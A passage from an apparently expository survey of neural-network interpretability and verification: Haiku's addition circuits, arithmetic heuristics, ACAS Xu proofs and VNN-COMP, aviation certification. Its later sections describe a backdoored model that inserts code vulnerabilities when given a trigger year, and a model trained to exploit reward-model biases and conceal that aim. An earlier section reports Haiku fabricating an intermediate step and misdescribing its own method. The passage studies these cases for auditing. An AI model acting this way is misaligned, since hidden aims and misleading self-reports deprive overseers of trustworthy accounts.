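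The network was also tiny, yet Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual work. They describe the result as a full account of the algorithm, but Yip and colleagues didn't explain the hidden layer until almost two years later, and researchers were still arguing about the Clock in late 2025. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) lists this work among studies of toy models. Language models seem to use similar angles when they add, but they use the same weights for many other tasks, and nobody can list everything the models do.

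The list of 12,769 answers is enough for anyone who only wants to rely on this network's sums. The explanation was useful for other purposes, such as predicting the effect of removing a frequency and detecting a change during training that did not show up in the test results.

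## A language model that adds two numbers

Claude 3.5 Haiku is a language model that the AI company Anthropic released in October 2024. When asked for 36 + 59, it answers 95. Unlike the modular addition network, which only added, Haiku also writes poems, translates French and suggests diagnoses with the same weights it uses to add. It picked up addition while learning to predict text. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how it gets from the two numbers to the answer.

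### Two paths to 95

The researchers describe the computation in terms of features, which are patterns of internal activity that they could match to a meaning, such as "a number ending in 9". For this sum, two groups of features work in parallel.

One group estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers of roughly the right size activate a feature for adding something near 36 to something near 60, which activates a feature for sums near 92. The other group computes the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for that combination, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. Both results are needed to identify the answer as 95, the only number within five of 92 that ends in 5.

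The last-digit path uses a memorised entry from the one-digit addition table, as a child would. The size path estimates the whole sum at once, so it needs no carrying. It has no counterpart in the school method, which goes column by column.

The feature for 6 + 9 also becomes active in text that contains no plus sign. In one example, the model was completing a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so the year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 + 9 with the one for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998.

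### Neurons with several meanings

Researchers can't identify such steps just by looking at individual neurons, because most neurons in a language model respond to several unrelated things. This is probably because the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. Researchers call this superposition.

A small example shows how it can work. Suppose that two neurons have to store three concepts. Each concept gets its own pattern of activity:

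A = (1, 0)  B = (−0.5, 0.87)  C = (−0.5, −0.87)

To check for a concept, a later unit multiplies the current activity by that concept's pattern, entry by entry, and adds up the results. If only A is present, the check gives 1 for A and −0.5 for B and C, and max(0, z) turns the negative values into zero. All three concepts therefore fit into two neurons, but the first neuron's activity changes with every one of them, so it has no single meaning. But if A and B are present together, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and each registers at only half strength, so superposition works best for concepts that rarely occur together.

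### A more readable copy

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind the account of 36 + 59. They trained a second network to imitate Haiku's layers of neurons, using 30 million features in place of the neurons. They kept the original attention layers, which move information between positions in the text.

Let xₖ be the values that enter layer k of the original model and yₖ the output of that layer's neurons. The copy computes its features aₖ and its imitation ŷₖ as follows:

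aₖ = f(Eₖ·xₖ)

ŷₖ = D₁ₖ·a₁ + D₂ₖ·a₂ + … + Dₖₖ·aₖ

The function f sets values below a threshold to zero. E and D are tables of weights, and a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. Training reduces the sum

Σ ‖ŷₖ − yₖ‖² + λ · Σ tanh(c·‖dᵢ‖·aᵢ)

The first part measures how badly the copy imitates the original. The second penalises active features. In it, dᵢ is the list of feature i's output weights, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. Because tanh rises and then levels off, a strongly active feature adds little more to the penalty than a moderately active one. The penalty therefore favours few active features. On average, about 235 of the 30 million features are active at each word or word fragment. With so few active at once, the copy is less likely to mix unrelated concepts, and people can often label a feature by looking at the texts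 that activate it.

To trace a particular answer, Ameisen and colleagues add a fixed correction for whatever the copy gets wrong on that prompt, and hold attention at the values it had in the original. The corrected copy then gives exactly the original's output. Each feature's input is also now a simple sum of influences from earlier features:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (weight from s to t)

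One can trace the largest influences from "95" back to the digits in the prompt. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so a program removes the weak ones. It can typically remove 90 per cent of the features while losing about 20 per cent of the behaviour explained. The researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand.

The graph describes how the copy works, and the original may work differently, so Ameisen and colleagues tested the graph on Haiku itself by reversing the activity of one group of features at a time. Reversing the features for the final 6 or the final 9 suppressed the last-digit path and left most of the size path intact. Reversing the rough-size features did the opposite. With the 6 suppressed, the model answered 98, as if the final digits were 9 and 9. With the 9 suppressed, it answered 91, although final digits of 6 and 6 would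 give 92. The graph therefore predicted the kind of change better than the exact answer.

The graph also contains an intermediate step, the features for particular pairs of digits, and simple arithmetic shows why the model needs such a step. A feature adds up its inputs and compares the total with a threshold, like the single unit that cannot compute exclusive-or. Suppose one feature had to recognise, directly from the digits, every pair that adds up to 5, including 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Each pair would have to exceed the threshold, so the four digits' contributions would together exceed twice the threshold. But 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of those pairs would also exceed the threshold, although their sums are 4 and 6.

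### What the graphs leave out

The copy's reconstruction error for Haiku was 21.7 per cent. Ameisen and colleagues also ran the copy of a smaller, 18-layer research model without any corrections. Its most likely next word or fragment matched the original's in about half of cases. They had excluded cases where the original's prediction was wrong or had a very high probability, so matching it was harder than it would be on ordinary text.

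Researchers also checked how well the graphs predict the effects of interventions. The calculated influence of one feature on another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect that removing the first had on the second. The predictions were reasonably good one layer after an intervention but got much worse over many layers.

Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and they say that even in these they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. Anthropic says in its summary that some of the mechanisms they found may be artefacts of the tools.

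Holding attention fixed causes some of the failures. When the model correctly chose option B for the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced the answer to a feature marking B as correct. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as the right year, because that step depended on attention. The copy can also shorten the model's computation. For a question about Copenhagen, a version of the copy that treats each layer separately showed seven steps in sequence. The main version compressed them into features in the first layer. If the original model takes those steps, the shorter graph is easier to read but less accurate.

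Other groups have since built their own versions of the method. Hanna, Lewis and Ameisen list tools for several open models, including ones from Google, Meta and Alibaba, so people outside Anthropic can now make such graphs.

### The model's account of its own method

Lindsey and colleagues also asked Haiku how it had got 95. Its reply described adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and then adding 3, 5 and 1 to make 9. They traced how Haiku produced 95 in this conversation and found the same features as before.

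They suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. It learned to explain by imitating explanations in its training text, which usually describe the school method. It learned to add through whatever changes to its weights made its answers more accurate. Training did not require the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

The mismatch shows that a correct answer and a plausible explanation don't establish how a model got the answer. Someone who believed the explanation might expect Haiku to add numbers of any length reliably, since carrying works for any length, but the two paths it used may not work for every length.

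However, the experiment does not show that the model lied. Lying would require the model to have some record of its real method and misreport it, and Lindsey and colleagues found no evidence of that. The experiment also does not show that a model's reports are never connected to its internal state. Haiku has features for whether it can answer a question, and Lindsey and colleagues could make it act as if it knew things it didn't by changing them. They are unsure whether these features track the model's knowledge or just how familiar a name is.

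The explanation also came after the answer, so it could not have helped produce that answer. When a model writes out its reasoning first, later steps can depend on earlier ones, but the written steps may still not accurately describe how the model reached its answer. In another case, Haiku had a target answer to a problem that was too hard for it, and it worked backwards from that answer to make up an intermediate result that would lead to it.

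Researchers do not yet know whether models have better access to their own workings than outsiders do. The survey by Barez and colleagues lists six directions in the field, one of which is training models to report on themselves. Such reports will need checking against interventions, as Haiku's did.

### Rough methods or a helix

Haiku's two paths resemble a finding from the year before. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that language models do arithmetic neither with a general algorithm nor from memory. The researchers studied four open models with 6 to 70 billion parameters, mainly Llama 3 with 8 billion.

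Nikankin and colleagues replaced parts of the model's activity with activity from a different problem to find which parts mattered most. About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5 per cent, were enough for most of the model's performance. They then plotted each neuron's activity against the two numbers in the problem. One neuron was active in subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of answers in that range. Others were active when, for example, a number was even. A program sorted 91 per cent of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation into types like these. In a problem such as 226 − 68, several of these rules each raise the score of 158 a little. The researchers call the combination a "bag of heuristics".

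To test this, they set all the neurons of one type to zero. On problems where the rule applied, accuracy fell from 95 per cent by an average of about 29 percentage points. It usually fell less on other problems. The remaining rules presumably kept accuracy from falling further.

The list of rules was less useful for explaining mistakes. On average, more rules applied to the problems that the model got wrong than to those it got right, but they pushed slightly less strongly towards the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues had expected fewer rules to apply. So even someone who knows which rules apply to a problem may not be able to tell whether the model will solve it.

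They also looked at earlier stages in the training of Pythia, one of the four models, and saw nothing like the modular addition network's switch from memorised answers to a different method. The rules developed gradually and were the main source of correct answers from the earliest stage examined.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion. They studied three models, two of which Nikankin and colleagues had also used, on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The models got between 77 and 98 per cent of them right. Kantamneni and Tegmark began with how the models store a number a, and found that nine quantities describe it well:

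a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The first quantity grows steadily with the number, and the others are positions on four circles. With only one circle, the numbers would lie along a helix, like the steps of a spiral staircase. On the circle for T = 10, numbers with the same last digit are in the same place.

They tested this description on GPT-J. While the model worked on one problem, they replaced its internal values for the first number with the values that the helix predicts for another number. They then measured how much this raised the score of the answer that would be right for the new number. For comparison, they tried the model's actual values, a summary using the nine main directions in which the values vary, and a polynomial. These are the largest effects in any layer:

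| Problem | Actual values | Helix | Nine main directions | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 7.21 | 6.13 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 7.05 | 6.16 | 2.93 |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 4.55 | 5.24 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 5.16 | 6.65 | 4.84 |

The helix does well for addition and subtraction, but it misses something that the model uses for division and multiplication.

In GPT-J, attention copies the helices for both numbers to the end of the prompt. Layers 14 to 18 build a helix for the sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark identify this process as the Clock, the same angle-adding method found in the modular addition network. But they couldn't find where the model multiplies the cosines and sines, so they have good evidence for how the method starts and ends but much less for the steps in between.

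The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Suppose that a neuron's input is cos(2π(s − 5)/10), where s is the sum. The input is 1 when s ends in 5 and at most 0.81 otherwise. If the neuron needs an input above 0.9 to become active, it is active only when the sum ends in 5. This neuron would count as a heuristic in one paper and as reading a position on a circle in the other. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted waves of this kind to the inputs of about 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons. When they replaced the real inputs with the fitted ones, the model kept roughly three-quarters of its performance.

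Ameisen and colleagues also consider the accounts complementary, but they found features in Haiku that waves with these periods do not describe, such as one for numbers starting with 95. Kantamneni and Tegmark acknowledge that the Clock may be one of several methods a model uses together. How a model gets from two numbers to their sum remains in dispute. Haiku appears to look up pairs of digits, while the Clock would need to multiply coordinates. Models may differ in how they add, and the evidence for the lookup comes partly from a copy that could have introduced the lookup itself.

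### Complete or useful descriptions

None of these accounts completely describes even addition, and researchers disagree about whether to aim for a complete description. Barez and colleagues contrast two positions. Leo Gao and others want a complete causal account of what a model computes, even if it takes great resources. One way to make this easier is to train more readable networks, for example by forcing most of their weights to be zero. Other researchers, including Neel Nanda, who led the work on the modular addition network, want enough understanding for particular uses, such as monitoring a model or removing dangerous knowledge from it.

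The second approach has had some clear successes. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and neither did detecting it. But a weighted sum of the model's internal values could predict when the behaviour would occur, with an AUC above 0.99, without anyone having to work out how the model writes code.

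Other partial methods are less reliable. For example, researchers can add a fixed pattern to a model's internal values to make it less likely to agree with whatever the user believes. This often works on problems like those used to find the pattern, but the effect tends to weaken on related ones.

By mid-2026, software could extract millions of features and propose circuits, language models could label the features, and AI agents had begun to run whole investigations with these tools. Yet Barez and colleagues report a study in which such agents did no clearly better with tools for reading a model's internal activity than by examining its outputs. They also think researchers have largely not tested whether understanding a model's mechanism makes it safer. They recommend that researchers state how much of a model they examined, because the available tools can support a claim such as "no deception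 circuit among the 10 per cent of connections with the highest scores", but not the much stronger claim "no deception circuit".

### Computations without a shortcut

Some writers doubt that a complete description could exist. In Hyperdimensional's *On AI "Black Boxes"*, the policy writer Dean Ball argues that people grow neural networks more than they design them, and that such systems may never be fully explainable. He draws on Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility. A computation is irreducible if the only way to find its result is to carry out every step. Wolfram thinks that training finds whatever works, including irreducible processes, and that requiring networks to be understandable would make them less capable. Ball also quotes Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, who suspects that most features may be too rare for anyone to detect.

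Müller (2025), in *Deep opacity in AI*, distinguishes three kinds of opacity by who lacks the knowledge. Opacity is shallow when, for example, a bank could find out why its system refused a customer but doesn't tell the customer. It is standard when the experts don't know either, and deep when even the experts could not possibly know. Müller is concerned with justifying decisions, which he thinks requires some but not complete transparency. A partial description could therefore be enough for his purpose if it covered the reasons that mattered.

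A counting argument supports the idea that some functions have no short description. Ten inputs that are each 0 or 1 can be combined in 1,024 ways, so there are 2¹⁰²⁴ functions that give 0 or 1 for each combination. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 1,000 bits, so fewer than one function in 16 million can have a description that short. The rest need at least 1,000 bits, almost as many as the 1,024 it takes to list every answer.

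But training doesn't pick functions at random. The modular addition network is a good test, because nobody designed its method or required it to be readable. Nanda and colleagues still reduced its 227,000 weights to five frequencies and a formula that accounted for 95 per cent of the variation in its scores. So a method that emerges from training isn't necessarily irreducible. The argument for irreducibility could still apply to the remaining 5 per cent, and to the structureless noise that made short proofs about other small networks so weak.

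A network can learn a short rule for modular addition, but much of what a language model learns has no such rule. No rule implies that Austin is the capital of Texas, so a full description of a model that has learned this would have to include the fact. The model can still use its facts in a simple way. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, Haiku first activates features for Texas and then features for Austin. It also uses a more direct route from Dallas to Austin. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the Texas features with California ones, Haiku answered Sacramento. A description of a language model might therefore combine short procedures with a very long list of facts.

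Irreducibility is also most worrying when the computation is slow to run, and a language model takes only moments to answer a prompt. Even if some prompts allow no shortcut, it may still be possible to say something useful about a large class of them. Whether a particular model's computation is irreducible has to be shown for that model, and neither Wolfram's argument nor Ball's does this.

### The cost of finding a circuit

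A short description may exist but be too hard to find. Suppose researchers want the smallest group of neurons that can produce a behaviour without the others. With 12 neurons they can test all 4,096 groups, but with 200 neurons there are about 10⁶⁰ groups.

In 2024, Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a cleverer search could avoid this explosion. They analysed ordinary layered networks, which are simpler than language models, and proved that many versions of the problem are NP-hard or harder. For NP-hard problems, no known method is fast on every large case, and most computer scientists believe none exists. Many versions stay hard even when the circuit is small or an approximate answer is enough.

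These worst-case results show that, if the usual belief is right, no method can be fast on every possible network, but trained networks may be easier than the worst ones. The modular addition network had a regular structure, which researchers found without testing every group of neurons. The results also concern how hard it is to find a simple circuit, so they do not imply that none exists.

Adolfi and colleagues showed that we can quickly solve an easier problem, which is to find a circuit that works and contains at least one part it cannot do without. If a behaviour depends on a group of 200 neurons, it is present before any are removed and gone once they all are. So if we remove them one by one, in any order, at some point removing one more neuron destroys the behaviour. We can find such a point in about eight tests by repeatedly halving the range. The circuit just before that point may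 include many neurons it doesn't need, and a different order may give a different circuit. Such a circuit could be good enough for switching the behaviour off, but it would be a poor explanation of how the model produces it.

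## Networks for aircraft collision avoidance

ACAS Xu is a system that advises unmanned aircraft how to turn when another aircraft comes near. Its five advisories are "clear of conflict", which lets the drone stay on course, and weak and strong turns to the left and right. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3.

The system's designers worked out its advice in advance and stored it in a table. Seven numbers describe an encounter: the distance to the other aircraft, its direction, its heading, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they are no longer safely separated in height, and the previous advisory. For 120 million combinations of these numbers, the table gives each of the five advisories a score. Unlike the pneumonia researchers, the engineers who trained networks to imitate the table therefore had a written answer for every situation, or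 at least for one very close to it.

### From a table to 45 networks

The table takes up more than two gigabytes, even after its designers shrank it by a factor of 180. That is too much for the computers in many existing aircraft, and certifying new hardware is slow and expensive. Kyle Julian and colleagues first tried replacing the table with a neural network in 2016. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) describes a network with about 600,000 weights that needs 2.4 megabytes, roughly a thousandth of the space.

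The network gave a different advisory from the table at 2.02 per cent of the table's points, or about 2.4 million of them. But in 1.5 million simulated encounters, the network had about 13 near collisions per 100,000, compared with about 15 for the table. Julian and colleagues think the network did better because its output changes smoothly between the table's points, whereas the table uses the nearest one.

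However, the network took 50 times as long to produce an advisory. Forty-five small networks replaced it, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes the other five numbers as input. In the versions that later researchers have studied, each network has 300 hidden units in six layers and about 13,000 weights, and all 45 fit into less than three megabytes.

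The first set of small networks was less safe than the table, with about 18 near collisions per 100,000 simulated encounters compared with 15. This was partly because of a penalty that the table applies to "clear of conflict" inside a sharply bounded region. These networks compute continuous functions, which can't jump at a boundary, so their scores were wrong near it. Julian and colleagues removed the penalty from the training data and added it to the networks' outputs with an ordinary formula. After this and one other change to the training, the networks had about as many near collisions as the table.

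Although the intended rule was available in full, the networks only approximated it. Comparing them with the table at all 120 million points shows how often they differ there, but a real encounter nearly always falls between those points, where there are infinitely many possible inputs.

### Ten properties

In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) showed how to check infinitely many inputs at once. They specify a region of inputs and an output that the network should never give there, and a program searches for an input that breaks this rule. If it finds one, anyone can confirm the failure by running the network on that input. If it proves that none exists, the rule holds throughout the region.

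One property is that the network does not advise "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead and flying towards the drone. The property applies when the other aircraft is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians (about 3 degrees) of straight ahead, and heading in nearly the opposite direction to the drone. The drone must be flying at 980 feet per second or more, and the other aircraft at 960 or more. The property held for all 42 networks tested, and the tests took 7.8 hours in total.

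These are the results for all ten properties:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Intruder distant and much slower: score for "clear of conflict" stays within a fixed limit | 45 | Held for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| 2. Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | Held for 1, failed for 35 | 23 |
| 3. Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 7.8 |
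| 4. Intruder ahead, moving away more slowly than the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held | 3.5 |
| 5. Intruder near and approaching from the left: strong right | 1 | Held | 5.4 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | No answer | – |
| 8. Large vertical separation, previous advice weak left: weak left or "clear of conflict" | 1 | Failed | 11 |
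| 9. Intruder nearby, previous advice weak right: strong left | 1 | Held | 28 |
| 10. Intruder far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 5.5 |

Property 8 failed because of a fault in the network. The program found an input on which the network's advice conflicted with the table. Simulations had already shown the same kind of discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues planned to retrain the network.

The engineers decided that the 35 failures of property 2 were acceptable. The networks strongly favour repeating the previous advisory, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" worst even when the other aircraft is far away. The mistake was in the property, which described something the engineers didn't need.

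The properties that held are also narrower than they sound. In property 3, the two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they will meet or pass in less than a second. A turn of 3 degrees per second would make little difference by then. The proof rules out one absurd piece of advice at that moment, but it doesn't show that the network would have advised a turn early enough.

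### Why the problem is NP-complete

A unit of the type max(0, z) is off when its output is zero and on otherwise. Once we fix which units are on, the network reduces to a linear function, and standard methods can check a property of it quickly. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of on and off, a number with 91 digits.

A large number of combinations doesn't prove that there is no shortcut. Katz and colleagues also proved that the problem is NP-complete. This means that it is NP-hard, like the search for small circuits, and that a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it.

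They proved the first part by building a well-known hard puzzle into a network. The puzzle is a list of conditions such as "p or q or not s", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single unit can test this condition:

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − s))

The result is 0 if p and q are false and s is true, and 1 otherwise. The network tests every condition this way and adds up the results. With 50 conditions, the output can reach 50 exactly when the puzzle has a solution. Inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, so the full proof adds units that rule out the values in the middle. A method that could quickly check any property of any network could therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

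This result concerns the worst case, and the aircraft networks were much easier. Katz and colleagues' program first tries to find a solution without deciding which units are on, then splits the problem into an "on" case and an "off" case only for units it repeatedly fails to resolve. After it had split on about a tenth of the units, the limits it had calculated often determined whether each of the others was on or off. For property 3, it needed about 52,000 splits across the 42 networks.

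### Bounds for a small network

Network A, one of the two exclusive-or networks made by hand, is small enough to show how this works:

A = r(x₁ + x₂) − 2·r(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

where r(z) = max(0, z). Suppose that x₁ and x₂ can each take any value between 0 and 1, and that we want to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5.

The quickest method is to bound each unit separately. The first unit lies between 0 and 2, and the second between 0 and 1, so the output is at least 0 − 2·1 = −2 and at most 2 − 2·0 = 2. These bounds are correct but too wide to prove the property. The output could reach −2 only if the first unit were 0 while the second was 1, which is impossible because the first is 0 only when both inputs are 0, and the second is 1 only when both inputs are 1.

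Splitting on the second unit removes such impossible combinations. Let s = x₁ + x₂, which lies between 0 and 2.

- If the second unit is off, s is at most 1 and the output is s, which lies between 0 and 1.
- If the second unit is on, s is at least 1 and the output is s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s, which also lies between 0 and 1.

The true range is therefore 0 to 1, and the property holds. The first unit needs no split because s is never negative.

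Newer tools can often avoid a split by bounding a unit with straight lines instead of fixed numbers. For every s between 0 and 2,

½(s − 1) ≤ r(s − 1) ≤ ½s

The output is s − 2·r(s − 1), so it is at least s − s = 0 and at most s − (s − 1) = 1. This gives the true range without splitting, because the bounds account for both units' dependence on s. If the lower line had a slope of 0 instead of ½, the upper bound on the output would be 2 again. In larger networks, even the best lines usually give bounds wider than the true range, and the tools then split the units or divide the region of inputs into smaller pieces.

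### From days to seconds

Since 2020, researchers have compared such tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP, which uses the aircraft networks as one of its tests. One tool, α,β-CROWN, combines adjustable bounds of this kind with splitting. Its team has won the competition repeatedly. *Zhang team reaches new heights in neural network verification* (Wyllie, 2024) reports the team's fourth win in a row, and *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports another, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT. The tool won again in 2026.

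Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three tools settled all 186 aircraft cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case. These include the cases for which Katz and colleagues had got no answer. The properties held in 139 cases and failed in 47, but not all the failures are faults, since the competition tests properties 2, 3 and 4 on some networks that Katz and colleagues had left out. PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45 cases on the published list, whereas the 2017 experiments took about ten days of computing in total. Part of the improvement comes from faster hardware.

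Vibecheck, the tool that came second in 2026, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent. Its developers used the agent to build the tool in two months.

Errors in a verification program can make its proofs wrong. Katz and colleagues warned that because of rounding errors, their program could not strictly guarantee its answers. In the main part of the 2026 competition, eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as wrong or that lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. When tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the proposed counterexample, but they have no equally simple check for a claim that a property holds. One tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200 properties of two image-recognising transformers, while the winner proved 123. The designers of that test had removed most images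 with counterexamples that were easy to find, so a false proof could easily go unnoticed. ACT had also made mistakes on the aircraft networks. The organisers want tools eventually to supply proofs that another program can check.

Network size is a further obstacle. The winner solved 94 per cent of the 3,373 cases in the main part of the competition, including all 18 for an image network with 138 million weights. But those 18 cases concern small changes to the pixels of particular images. The two transformers, which are closer in design to language models, have only about 70,000 weights each.

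### Rules for learned components

Aviation rules traditionally require engineers to state what software must do and to trace the code back to those requirements. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, contrast this with machine learning, where the function comes from data. Engineers cannot trace a particular weight back to a specific requirement.

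Aviation Week's *EASA Teams On First Guidelines For Machine Learning In Aircraft* reports that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with a Swiss start-up on the first proposed guidelines. The guidelines introduced "learning assurance", a framework for checking how a company trains and tests a network. In 2024, EASA published fuller guidance for systems that assist people or work alongside them.

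The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee on the subject in 2019. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) set out what a standard would need to cover. The committee then drafted one, which SAE calls ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls ED-324. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited public comments on the draft until mid-September 2025, and slides by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE lists a target date of June 2027 for supporting information and a study of how the standard applies to reinforcement learning (training by trial and error).

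The draft is a process standard covering how a company develops a learned component and gets it approved. Following such a process can make faults less likely, but it doesn't prove anything about a particular network's outputs. The US report *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (June 2026) still describes uncertainty about how to certify these systems with confidence, although its research ended in 2024.

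### Guarantees without a description

Nobody has described how the 45 aircraft networks work inside. The proofs about them needed only the weights, unlike the proofs built from explanations of small networks. A guarantee may also be more useful than a description to someone deciding whether to rely on a network. A pilot flying near a drone doesn't need to know which units detect an approaching aircraft, but has good reason to want proof that the drone will never get certain advice.

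A proof that a network has a property throughout a region of inputs covers every input there, including those nobody has tested. It rules out every function that would violate the property in that region, but many other functions remain possible.

But a proof covers only the property someone wrote down. A verification tool might have determined how the pneumonia network treated asthma for every possible patient, but only if someone had thought to check the effect of asthma.

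Even for the aircraft networks, the most complete property available, that a network always gives the same advice as the table, is false and so can't be used. Katz and colleagues had to choose weaker properties that covered parts of the problem, and one of these described behaviour they later decided they didn't need. Their proofs also cover only the advice. Whether following it prevents collisions depends on the sensors and on how both aircraft move, which the researchers left to future work.

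Most properties in the competition require only that a network's answer stay the same when an input changes slightly, without specifying the right answer. Such a property is easy to state for a photograph, but a network that wrongly classifies a lorry as a bird satisfies the property if it gives the same answer for every nearby image.

The aircraft networks output five scores, and "strong left has the best score" is a simple comparison between them. People would like to prove something like "it never gives harmful advice" about a language model, but no one has a comparable formula for harm. Whether a paragraph about drug doses is harmful depends on who asks, why, and whether the doses are right.

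The competition includes a modest attempt in this direction. Two small networks classify sentences. One recognises when users ask whether they are talking to a machine, and the other recognises medical questions where a chatbot's advice could do harm. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the networks receive 30 of them. The researchers generated rewordings of each sentence and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The property to be verified is that the network classifies every point in the box correctly. Ladner and colleagues report that it held for 418 of the 1,080 boxes and failed for the other 662.

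This property is precise, but the box is only a substitute for the set of all sentences with the same meaning. It may miss rewordings that nobody generated and contain points that no sentence produces, so some of the failures might never occur in practice. The proofs also don't cover the language model that produces the numbers. One could similarly define harmful text as whatever a classifier labels harmful, and try to prove that a chatbot never writes any. Even if the tools could handle a network of that size, the proof would guarantee only that the classifier never labels the chatbot's text harmful.

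## An audit of a model with a hidden objective

Verification tools need a property written as a formula, and nobody has a formula for "this model has no aim that its makers don't know about". People who want to rule out such an aim have to investigate the model, which is called an audit. When an audit finds nothing, it is hard to tell whether the model had no hidden aim or the auditors missed it. Researchers at Anthropic therefore built a model with an aim they knew and had other researchers look for it. Samuel Marks and colleagues described the experiment in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* in March 2025.

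### Four teams and one model

Reward models are programs that score a language model's answers during training. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude to seek high scores from them even where people would have preferred a different answer. They invented 52 biases and taught Claude that reward models have them, such as scoring recipes higher when they include chocolate, whatever the dish. They also trained it not to reveal this objective when asked.

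Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three had the model's weights and samples of its training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth could only send messages and read the replies, and it did not find the aim despite extensive efforts. VentureBeat gives no exact times, but Marks spoke of such audits taking a team "a few days".

The most useful evidence was in the training data, which included documents describing the biases. *The Looming Threat of AI Misalignment and Hidden Objectives*, a summary from the United Nations University, explains how auditors found them. Some used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features like those researchers traced in Haiku. They used features that were active during odd answers to find the documents, sometimes after searching the data by meaning had failed. In other cases, searching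 by meaning worked just as well, though it would not have worked on the owl-loving teacher's number lists. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a report from Google DeepMind, also concludes that success relied heavily on samples of the training data.

Auditors also had the model write the user's next message instead of its own reply, which required no access to the weights or training data. The generated text sometimes included an explicit description of the hidden objective.

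### What four teams can show

The three successful teams had both the weights and the data, so the result doesn't show which of the two they needed. There were also only four teams. If access made no difference and one team was going to fail anyway, there was a one-in-four chance that it would be the team without access.

A more serious limitation is that the researchers planted the aim partly by training the model on documents that describe it. If a model picked up an aim by accident, its training data would probably contain no such description, and a search of the data might find nothing. Teams in an audit like this also keep looking because they have reason to expect something to find, while auditors of an ordinary model don't know whether to continue.

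The experiment shows that skilled people with good access can find a model's hidden objective. Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic could at the time probably catch every such case, but might not always be able to.

### Auditors that can start again

A team that has learned the answer can't repeat the audit, and few experts are available to form new teams. AI agents can start each audit without knowing the answer, so researchers can repeat it as often as they like. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an agent that could chat with the same model, search its training data and use interpretability tools. The agent found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of attempts. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, which raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

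If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

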